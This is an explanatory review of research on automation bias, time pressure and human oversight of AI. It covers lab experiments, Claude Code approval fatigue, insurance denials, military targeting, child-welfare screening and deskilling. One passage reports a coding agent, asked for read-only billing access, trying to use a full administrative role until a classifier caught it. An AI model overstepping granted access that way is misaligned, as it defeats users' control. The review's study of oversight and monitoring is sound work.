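| Pull of the AI's estimate, from 0 to 1 | 0.48 | 0.54 |

Time pressure did not change how often the experts gave up a correct judgement. But with only 19 cases in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a rise from 7% to 10%.

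The overturned judgements were off by 27.8 points under the countdown and by 19.4 points without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. However, they did not test this difference, and the errors varied so much that a gap of 8 points between two sets of 19 judgements could well be due to chance. The published spreads suggest an interval of about −4 to 21 points for the gap.

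There is better evidence that the AI's estimates influenced experts more under time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues measured this influence with a version of the weight of advice that always lies between 0 and 1, and found a statistically significant rise from 0.48 to 0.54. Experts who were more experienced, or who had been more confident in their estimates when working alone, moved less towards the AI's estimates.

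This stronger pull may have been reasonable, because the countdown made the experts' own estimates worse. If the AI is about as accurate as an expert with no countdown, and their errors are independent, the earlier formula gives a best weight of 0.50 on the AI's estimate. When the expert's typical error grows from 13.6 to 15.3 points, the best weight rises to 0.56. Rosbach and colleagues observed the same increase of 0.06. The calculation is rough, because a pathologist and an AI that look at the same image will make some of the same errors. But it shows that hurried experts can give the AI's estimate more weight without becoming less careful about when to trust it.

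The design also makes it hard to tell how much of the change in estimates the AI caused. Everyone judged the images alone first and then with the AI, and nobody judged them twice without it. An expert who first estimated 24% might say 27% two weeks later for no particular reason. If the AI's estimate was also above 25%, and wrong, this would count as an overturned judgement. A group that repeated the task without AI would show how many of the 38 overturned judgements were due to ordinary inconsistency.

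### A chatbot that people may ignore

In these experiments, the software showed everyone the AI's answer. Many office workers can instead choose whether to ask a chatbot, and a deadline might change that choice. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 people in which using an AI assistant based on GPT-4o was optional.

The participants solved seven problems from a test in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In a famous problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the correct answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

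In Study 1, which had no time limit, people without the assistant solved 45.8% of the problems. People with access to it solved 71.0% when it was set to give the right answer and 31.5% when it was set to give the wrong one. They consulted it on just over half of the problems, and when they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. They were also more confident than people without it (77% against 65%), though about half of its answers were wrong.

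Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's answer with little scrutiny and stop reasoning for themselves. Their results clearly show that people accepted wrong answers, but not how much they thought first. Someone might check an explanation, fail to find the flaw and accept it. The people who opened the chat may also have been those who had no good answer of their own, which would make the 80% higher than if everyone had seen the advice.

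Study 2 gave 228 people 30 seconds per problem and 257 people unlimited time. Everyone also solved one problem without the assistant.

| | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Consulted the assistant | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Followed it when it was right | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed it when it was wrong | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Correct with the assistant available | 51.9% | 38.9% |
| Correct without it | 46.9% | 32.6% |

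Shaw and Nave had expected the time limit to increase reliance on the AI, but these figures show that people consulted the assistant slightly less often and were less likely to follow its correct answers. Running out of time counted as a wrong answer, so some participants may have read the correct solution but not entered it within the 30 seconds. That would fit the idea that a deadline leaves no time for advice.

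The time limit barely reduced how often people followed wrong answers, perhaps because the assistant's wrong answer was always the tempting one. Hurried people are more likely to think of that answer unaided, and they then appear to have followed the AI. However, the difference between the limit's effects on following right and wrong advice could be due to chance.

A further analysis pooling all three studies does point to more surrender under time pressure. It covers the cases in which people consulted the assistant and it gave a wrong answer. Overall, people followed the wrong answer in 73% of these cases, rejected it and solved the problem in 20%, and rejected it but still got the problem wrong in 7%. Under the time limit, successful rejections fell by about 12 percentage points, to 6%. The odds of surrender rather than successful rejection were 3.2 times as high with the time limit as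 without it (95% interval 1.03 to 9.88).

But about eight of those 12 points went to people who rejected the AI's answer and then failed to find the right one, rather than to people who followed it. The deadline took away most of the benefit of rejecting the AI's answer. A rule that guarantees the right to overrule an AI does little good if the reviewer has no time to work out a better answer.

Shaw and Nave also conclude that the assistant buffered the effect of the deadline when the assistant was right. Under the time limit, people who used it regularly got 71% of those problems right, far more than people without it did in unlimited time. But they had chosen to use it regularly, so they may differ from the others in other ways. In the pooled data, correct advice raised accuracy with or without the time limit, but the limit lowered accuracy by the same 13.5 points whether people had correct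 advice or no assistant.

### Money and feedback

In Study 3, Shaw and Nave tested whether rewards and feedback would make people more careful. About half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. The rest received no such rewards or feedback.

| | No reward or feedback | Reward and feedback |
|---|---|---|
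| Followed the assistant when it was right | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Rejected it when it was wrong | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Correct when the assistant was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Correct without the assistant | 42.4% | 64.2% |

Reward and feedback made people better at telling right advice from wrong. If we treat these rates like the acceptance rates in the signal detection analysis, *d′* is about 0.3 without the reward and feedback and 1.2 with them. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier *d′* of 0.43, because they also include people who had reached the AI's answer themselves. Still, the improvement is much larger than in the experiments with explanations, and it supports the argument by Berger, Burton and colleagues that feedback deserves more attention.

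The study can't separate the effect of the feedback from that of the money. Paying some of the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment for accuracy did not improve their performance, which makes feedback the more likely cause, but they were experts doing a different task. The feedback was also unusually informative. Users can tell after two or three problems that an assistant is unreliable if it is wrong half the time, but they might need hundreds of cases to notice the errors of an AI that is right 97% of the time.

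Study 3 had no time limit, so it does not show that reward and feedback would help hurried people. Rewards for speed, which are common in workplaces, could have the opposite effect. Even the careful group followed more than half of the wrong answers.

GPT-4o is now an old model, but its age matters less than usual because the experimenters dictated its answers. A newer model would probably fail fewer simple puzzles, and its remaining errors might be harder to spot than the wrong answers that a well-known test was designed to expose.

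### Why less time sometimes means less reliance

Other researchers have found that a shorter deadline can make people follow the AI less. *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023) separated two periods that most experiments combine. Participants first looked at a case and gave their own answer, then saw the AI's suggestion and made a final decision. They were more likely to follow the AI when they had more time for the final decision. The effect of the time allowed for the first answer depended on the task. Participants generally stuck to their first answers.

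Since these participants answered before seeing the AI's advice, their behaviour fits both stronger anchoring on their own answers and a lack of time to take in the advice. It doesn't fit the idea that hurried people check less and accept whatever the AI says.

Whether people answered before or after seeing the AI's advice might explain the conflict. Overreliance rose most clearly when people saw the advice first, and Cao and colleagues found less reliance when people had already answered. The pathologists also count as seeing the advice first. They had given their own estimates two weeks earlier, but in the second round the AI's estimate was on the screen with the image.

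A face-matching experiment shows that order can't be the whole explanation. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked whether they showed the same person. Participants answered, saw a simulated recognition system's answer, and then answered again. The experimenters had truthfully told them that the system was right 92.3% of the time. As in the experiment by Cao and colleagues, people answered before seeing the system's answer, but here a shorter time limit made them rely on the system more.

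The two experiments shortened different parts of the decision. In the face-matching task, people saw the photographs for only two seconds. They had only a weak impression of the faces and couldn't look again to check the system's answer, so it made sense to accept it, given that the system was right in 12 out of 13 cases. Cao and colleagues instead cut the time for the final decision, which leaves people with the answer they already have.

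| Experiment | When people saw the advice | What the limit shortened | Reliance with less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaroop and colleagues | With the puzzle | The whole decision | Rose |
| Swaroop and colleagues | After their own answer | Both steps | Rose marginally |
| Rosbach and colleagues | With the image | The whole decision | Stronger pull, but no more overturned judgements |
| Shaw and Nave, Study 2 | When they asked for it | The whole decision | No reliable change |
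| Hua and colleagues | After their own answer | Viewing the faces | Rose |
| Cao and colleagues | After their own answer | The final decision | Fell |
| Cao and colleagues | After their own answer | Viewing the case | Depended on the task |

This explanation accounts for most of the table, but it was developed after the results were known. The experiments also differ in task, participants and AI accuracy. A proper test would use one task and vary both the order and which stage has less time.

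The face-matching results also show why right and wrong advice should be counted separately. People gained most from the system when they had only two seconds, yet they did not accept significantly more of its errors than at other speeds. Relying on the system in this way seems a sensible response to a weak first impression. But each participant saw only two wrong verdicts at each speed, so the experiment might have missed a modest rise in accepted errors. At every speed, people did worse when the system was wrong, and on average they were less accurate with its help than the system was alone.

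The psychologists Rieger and Manzey come closest to directly testing whether the order of automated advice and human inspection matters under time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues cite their 2022 work as an example of people relying less on automation when time is short. In two luggage-screening experiments, participants had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray. When an automated aid gave advice before the inspection, the shorter limit reduced accuracy whether or not people had the aid. When the advice came afterwards, the shorter limit reduced accuracy only for people without the aid. In both experiments, people with the aid mostly did worse than the aid alone, so hurried participants can't simply have copied it.

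This supports letting people judge first even when time is short, as long as they still have time to consider the advice. But the two orders were tested in separate experiments, and judging first protected accuracy in one task, where people had a few seconds per image. In the alien puzzles, hurried people lost about the same amount of accuracy in either order.

An aid can also keep accuracy up while people check less. Rieger and Manzey, in *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, start from the idea that an aid might offset the harm that time pressure does to visual search. Hua and colleagues describe a medical search experiment in which a highly reliable aid did reduce that harm, but hurried people with the aid searched less of the X-ray. Their accuracy then depends more on the aid, and they would be less likely to notice if it began to miss things. In the luggage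 experiment in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, however, people were slightly less accurate with an aid (86.3%) than without one (88.3%), and time pressure reduced accuracy from 90.4% to 83.7%.

### What a deadline could do to a team

Each of these experiments paired one person with an AI. Adding more people could help because one might catch an error that another missed, but it could also make things worse because teams need time to share information and settle disagreements.

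A deadline could also give an AI more power even if nobody trusts it more than before. In the earlier example of two people and an AI with one vote, the AI decided the 42% of cases in which the people disagreed. If discussion normally settles half of those disagreements, the AI decides 21% of cases, and a deadline that leaves no time for discussion raises its share to 42%. Measuring how often each person changes her mind after seeing the AI's answer would not reveal this shift.

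The group experiments described earlier can't show whether this happens. For example, every group of baseball fans had the same four and a half minutes for each forecast. A useful experiment would give some teams enough time to talk and others too little, and record who or what settled each disagreement.

An experiment on whether boundaries hold would also have to let people break them. In the alien puzzles, the software made participants answer before they saw any advice, so they couldn't skip that step however late it was. Shaw and Nave let people choose whether to consult the assistant, but gave them no rule about when they should or shouldn't. Neither experiment can show whether a team would keep to a boundary that it could ignore.

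To test that, researchers could tell teams to record their own answer before they open the AI's, but leave the AI's answer one click away. They could then use the log to count how many people open it early as the deadline gets shorter. Planted errors, as suggested for the insurer, would help identify people who typed a quick guess only so they could open the AI's answer.

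## Boundaries in workplaces with heavy caseloads

Time pressure at work usually comes from the number of cases, rather than from a clock as in the experiments. Suppose an AI produces 600 outputs a day and company policy says that a person reviews every one. Three reviewers with six hours each have 1,080 minutes between them, or 1.8 minutes per output. If a real check takes five minutes, they can check 216 outputs, or 36%. Checking all 600 would take 50 hours a day, so the company would need nine reviewers.

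With only three reviewers, the backlog grows by 384 outputs a day if every output waits for a proper check. After five days it reaches 1,920 outputs, almost nine days of work. If customers or managers won't accept the delay, reviewers will start to approve outputs they haven't properly checked, and the log will still show the 600 reviews a day that the policy requires.

A quick look at every output is sometimes at least as good as a proper check of a few. Suppose 30 of the 600 outputs are wrong, and a five-minute check catches 80% of the errors in the outputs it covers.

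| What the reviewers do | Outputs they look at | Errors they catch, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Check a random 216 for five minutes each | 216 | 8.6 |
| Look at all for 1.8 minutes, catching 20% of errors | 600 | 6.0 |
| Look at all for 1.8 minutes, catching 40% of errors | 600 | 12.0 |
| Check the 216 with the lowest AI confidence, which contain 70% of the errors | 216 | 16.8 |

The quick look beats the random check if it catches more than 29% of errors, but a company can't know whether it does without measuring its reviewers' catch rate. The option in the last row is the best here, and the MASAI trial did something similar when it gave only the riskiest mammograms a second reader. But this option requires useful confidence scores, and the company would have to admit that nobody reviews the other 384 outputs.

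### Approving what a coding agent does

Claude Code is a tool from Anthropic in which an AI agent writes and runs code for the user. Until August 2026, it normally asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click without reading. But a high approval rate doesn't prove careless review. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who reads every request and refuses only the dangerous ones will approve 99.9%.

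Users also reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. They may reject a safe plan because they want a different approach, so this rate doesn't measure how well they spot danger.

Testing people with a planted error gives much better evidence. Anthropic had an outside company hire 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command.

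Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. Approving may have become a habit. The fall could also partly reflect who was still being tested late in a session, since the testers who got through that many requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

The results probably don't carry over exactly to people's own projects. Testers had no code of their own to lose, and someone protecting a customer database might read more carefully than they did. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous, and subtler ones would be harder to catch.

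Anthropic used the test to compare people with "auto mode", in which a separate AI classifier checks each action and blocks risky ones. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. Testers caught six of the 116 it missed. If both had checked every command, they would have stopped 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone.

Anthropic sells the product and benefits if it interrupts people less, so an independent replication would be useful. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Auto mode doesn't block everything, since about 10% of sessions at Gusto, one of the companies that use it, contain a block. It also lets 11% of the dangerous commands through, as the programmer Simon Willison points out.

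Auto mode has been the default for many users since August, and most actions now go ahead without the user's approval. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the tool returns to manual approval. If Anthropic's results hold up, auto mode stops more dangerous commands but gives people less control over individual actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

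Many users had already given up some of that control. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let certain commands run without a permission request, and most of these rules in effect allowed any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. The 97% approval rate excludes actions that no longer needed approval.

People can also control an agent by stopping it while it works. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% to about 9% of turns. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

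Anthropic suggests that experienced users have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. The Decoder, a technology news site, is more sceptical and emphasises that these users don't intervene much more often. If experienced users also have longer turns, each turn allows more time for something to go wrong, and interruptions per hour might not rise.

Interruptions are also an imperfect measure of disagreement. In a sample of 500,000, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in about 32% of interruptions. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help. Claude itself classified the reasons, and Anthropic couldn't check the underlying conversations by hand because of privacy. Neither dataset includes how long people looked at a request before approving it.

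An AI can also try to exceed a boundary. Anthropic reports that when someone at the company asked the agent to set up read-only billing access, it tried to use a role with full administrative control, and auto mode caught the mismatch.

### Denying health insurance claims

A user who approves a bad command usually damages their own project, but when an insurer's doctor approves a wrong denial, the patient gets the bill. In March 2023, ProPublica reported that Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, had a system called PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis") that let company doctors reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. The system picked out the claims, and a doctor signed the denials.

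According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied about 60,000 claims in one month. Even if she had done nothing else for 160 working hours, she would have had less than ten seconds per claim. Checking each of those 60,000 claims for five minutes would have taken 5,000 hours, a month's work for about 31 doctors.

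*Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, from Becker's Payer Issues, repeats a former Cigna doctor's account of the process: "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time." That is a fifth of a second per claim, which is too fast for anyone to compare a diagnosis with a medical file.

Cigna disputes that it denied claims carelessly. According to The Hospitalist, the company says it uses the technology to verify the coding on standard, low-cost procedures and to pay doctors faster. If PxDx applied a clear coverage rule correctly, the denials could have been right even though nobody opened the files. The review times are strong evidence that doctors exercised very little control over individual claims, but they don't show how many denials were wrong.

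Successful appeals could provide some evidence of how many denials were wrong, but only indirectly. In a letter to Cigna that ProPublica later reported on, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a member of Congress, pointed out that about 80% of certain denials were overturned on appeal. Those were denials of approval before treatment, not PxDx denials, and she only asked what would follow "if these figures are at all illustrative". People are also more likely to appeal when they have a good case. If five of 100 patients appeal and four win, at least four denials were wrong, but the other 95 could all have been right or all wrong.

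The documents also don't show how often doctors disagreed with the software. If it had selected 301,000 claims and doctors had paid 1,000 of them, they would have rejected its suggestion 0.3% of the time. If it had selected 400,000 and they had paid 100,000, the rate would have been 25%. That would be hard to reconcile with the former doctor's account, but it would look quite different from 0.3% in court.

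Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023, arguing that state law required it to examine each claim individually. Hilton reports in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* that the judge rejected some of their legal claims but let them amend the complaint. The case was still open on 24 August 2026, when both sides filed a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) asking the court to extend its deadlines. ProPublica's figures therefore still rest on its reporting from company documents, and the lawsuit's account of what Cigna did is still an allegation.

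Cigna may not be unusual. NFP, an insurance broker, cites a US Senate committee report that linked AI-based claims software to a surge in denials of post-hospital care. But a rise in denials doesn't show how carefully people reviewed them.

### Approving military targets

The best-known claims about hurried target review concern the Israeli army's operations in Gaza. In April 2024, Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* on Lavender, a system that marked people as suspected militants. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. One said he spent about twenty seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to make sure the person was a man, and reviewed dozens of targets a day.

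The officers also said the army had checked a sample and found that about 10% of the people Lavender marked were not militants. If so, checking the person's sex would catch very few errors, because any man the system wrongly marked would pass. Even a reviewer who did this check perfectly would have had little control over whom the army attacked.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that military rules require analysts to examine each target independently. Some officers could have ignored the written procedure even if the military described it accurately, so these statements don't settle what happened in practice. The recollections of a few officers also don't show how common such short reviews were.

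The claims don't include a rejection rate, so without the approval records, outsiders can't tell how many targets officers refused or how many of those refusals were right. The Pentagon official who said a human is always involved in critical decisions also gave no times or rejection rates for US systems.

Heavy caseloads may not fully explain such short reviews, since fifty targets at twenty seconds each take only 17 minutes. If the officer's account is accurate, orders, the pace of operations or trust in the system may have contributed as much to the speed as workload did. In that case, adding reviewers would not be enough to slow the reviews down.

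### Screening calls about child abuse

People who work with AI don't always accept its answers. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-welfare hotline workers decide whether a report of possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation. Since August 2016, a tool has shown them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on official records about the family. If the tool estimates a high enough risk that a child will be placed outside the home, the call is labeled a "mandatory screen-in". Despite the name, a worker can decide against an investigation, but only with a supervisor's approval.

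For a time, a technical fault gave the tool wrong information, such as a zero where the records showed an earlier event. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this fault to study real decisions from the tool's first 17 months. They compared the score each worker had seen with the score the tool should have shown. Creating such errors on purpose would have been unethical, because children could have been harmed.

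When a call was labelled "mandatory", workers sent it for investigation 66% of the time, and they still did so 57% of the time when the label was wrong. They were therefore more likely to reject wrong labels than right ones, even though rejecting a label took extra effort.

Workers were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation if the score should have been higher, and about 30% otherwise. The results supported their judgement, as the agency later offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

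One likely reason is that workers had other information. They had heard the call, and they could open the official records that the tool had misread. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that having time to look at the records helped too, but they don't report how long workers spent on each call. New workers who have always had the score might be less willing to reject it.

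A worker who rejected a score also may not have noticed the fault. Risk is only one reason to investigate, and a worker might decide not to because of what the caller said or because a recent investigation had found nothing. A score counts as "wrong" here if it differs from the one De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated later. Some records had changed by then, for example because a different adult had become the suspected abuser, so a few of the differences may not have come from the fault.

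### Time and disagreement

The table shows how long people took and how often they disagreed. A dash means the sources give no figure.

| Work | Who decided | Time per case | How often they disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | The user | – | 3% of permission requests, 39% of plans |
| Cigna's PxDx | A company doctor | 1.2 seconds on average | – |
| Lavender | An intelligence officer | About 20 seconds, according to one officer | – |
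| Allegheny County | A call worker, with a supervisor for some rejections | – | 34% of "mandatory" labels |

Every row is missing one of the two figures. Nobody has published the call workers' times, so we can't conclude that they disagreed more because they had more time. The laboratory experiments could vary the deadline and keep everything else the same. Comparing these workplaces can't show what time pressure does, because they also differ in their staff, their software and the consequences of a mistake.

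An organisation could fill this gap from its own records. It would need to know when a reviewer opened each case, what the reviewer decided, and whether a later check found that decision to be right. It could then compare the same person's decisions on busy and quiet days. The times would need careful interpretation, because a reviewer may open a file and then take a break.

### Whether people lose the skill to check

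More time does little to help a reviewer who can no longer do the task without the AI. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for this loss of skill among 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In a colonoscopy, the doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The centres introduced an AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen, then used it on some days and not on others.

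In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it. The difference of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex. Sánchez, who reviewed the research on AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence on deskilling.

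There are good reasons to doubt that the AI caused the fall. The study was not a randomised comparison of doctors with and without exposure to AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have affected the result. For example, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before the AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that the adjustment didn't capture.

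Even on days with the AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, down from 28.4% before they had any AI. An earlier trial of the same device had found a relative increase of about 20%, which would have raised their rate to about 34%. If the doctors had only lost their unaided skill, the AI should have made up for much of the loss. A change in the patients would lower detection both with and without the AI, and so would a general decline in the doctors' attention. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

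The fall was also largest at the two centres that had started with the highest detection rates. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed the same. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which might have shown whether they had become less thorough.

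If the effect is real, it also matters for trials of AI. Many randomised trials compare colonoscopies done with and without AI by doctors who use it regularly. Budzyń and colleagues point out that if these doctors now do worse without AI than they used to, part of the AI's apparent benefit comes from a weaker comparison group.

A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find a loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

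| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment, neither group's detection rate differed significantly between the first and last periods. But the confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as large as the fall in Poland. The trial is good evidence against a very large loss of skill, but weaker evidence against a moderate one.

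The Polish study also measured doctors who were still using the AI on other days, while the Norwegian study measured doctors who had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once the AI is gone. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have relied on the AI much, since they found no more growths with it than without it.

AI might help people learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on quality measures than those who had trained without it. But the study looked back at only six doctors, so individual talent could easily explain the difference.

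In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that people who hand part of a task to a reliable tool naturally practise that part less and turn their attention to other parts. They see this as harmful only if an organisation fails to preserve the skills people need when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. Replying to this letter and others, Budzyń and two co-authors write that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that only rigorous trials can show whether the effect is real.

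For a team with a heavy caseload, practice without AI takes time away from checking outputs. If the three reviewers in the first example each spent one of their six hours on it, they could check 180 outputs a day instead of 216. But the team would also learn how accurate its members are on their own, which it needs to know before it can decide what they should review.

### Measures that test whether review works

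Planted errors are the most direct test of whether reviewers catch mistakes. In Anthropic's study, the approval rate was consistent with either careful or careless review, but most testers missed a planted command that was clearly dangerous. With 1,053 testers, the 13.6% catch rate has a 95% interval of about 12% to 16%. A small team can't estimate its catch rate that precisely, but the earlier example with 50 planted errors showed that a rougher estimate is enough.

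The planted errors should resemble the AI's real ones. The faulty scores in Allegheny County were relatively easy to question because the correct information was in the records. A reviewer who catches such errors might still not notice when a well-written summary leaves out an important fact. The team also needs a reliable way to stop a planted error from doing harm. Anthropic changed only the text that testers saw, so the dangerous command did not run when they approved it.

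Telling reviewers afterwards which errors they missed might also help them catch more. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, people who received rewards and immediate feedback rejected wrong answers about twice as often. Planted errors would give reviewers some of that feedback, which most lack because they learn the true outcome late or never. No study described here has tested this in a real job, and reviewers could come to resent the test or learn to recognise the planted cases.

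A caseload cap limits how many cases one person may review. If a real check takes five minutes and a reviewer has six hours a day, the cap should be 72 cases a day. None of the oversight laws described earlier sets a cap. The best evidence for one is indirect, because nobody compared capped with uncapped sessions. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 requests. Even the early rate was very low, so with a cap alone, testers would still have missed most of the dangerous commands.

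A cap also needs a rule for the cases above it. In the first example, three reviewers capped at 72 outputs each would leave 384 outputs a day. These could wait, go to extra staff or go out without review. If the team doesn't choose among these options, someone will have to choose under pressure. Managers may also be tempted to shorten the official time for a check from five minutes to two, which would raise each reviewer's cap to 180 and make the policy appear to work again.

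Audits of overrides check whether people were right to reject the AI's answer. The study of Allegheny County is in effect such an audit, and it showed that workers added useful judgement when the scores were too low. But as is common in such audits, the evidence was uneven. The agency learned more about families it investigated, so it knew much less about the calls that workers had screened out. A reviewer could reassess a random sample of those calls without seeing the score or the first decision.

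Auditing only the overrides will miss the errors that people accepted. Suppose the three reviewers override 12 of the 600 outputs, and ten of these overrides are right. If 30 outputs are wrong, the reviewers have still approved 20 of them, even though most of their overrides were right. Checking 100 random approvals would find about three of these errors. This is a rough estimate, but it is enough to show that there are more mistakes among the approvals than among the overrides. At five minutes each, the 100 checks would take more than eight hours, so a team of three would have to spread them over several weeks or hire someone else to do them.
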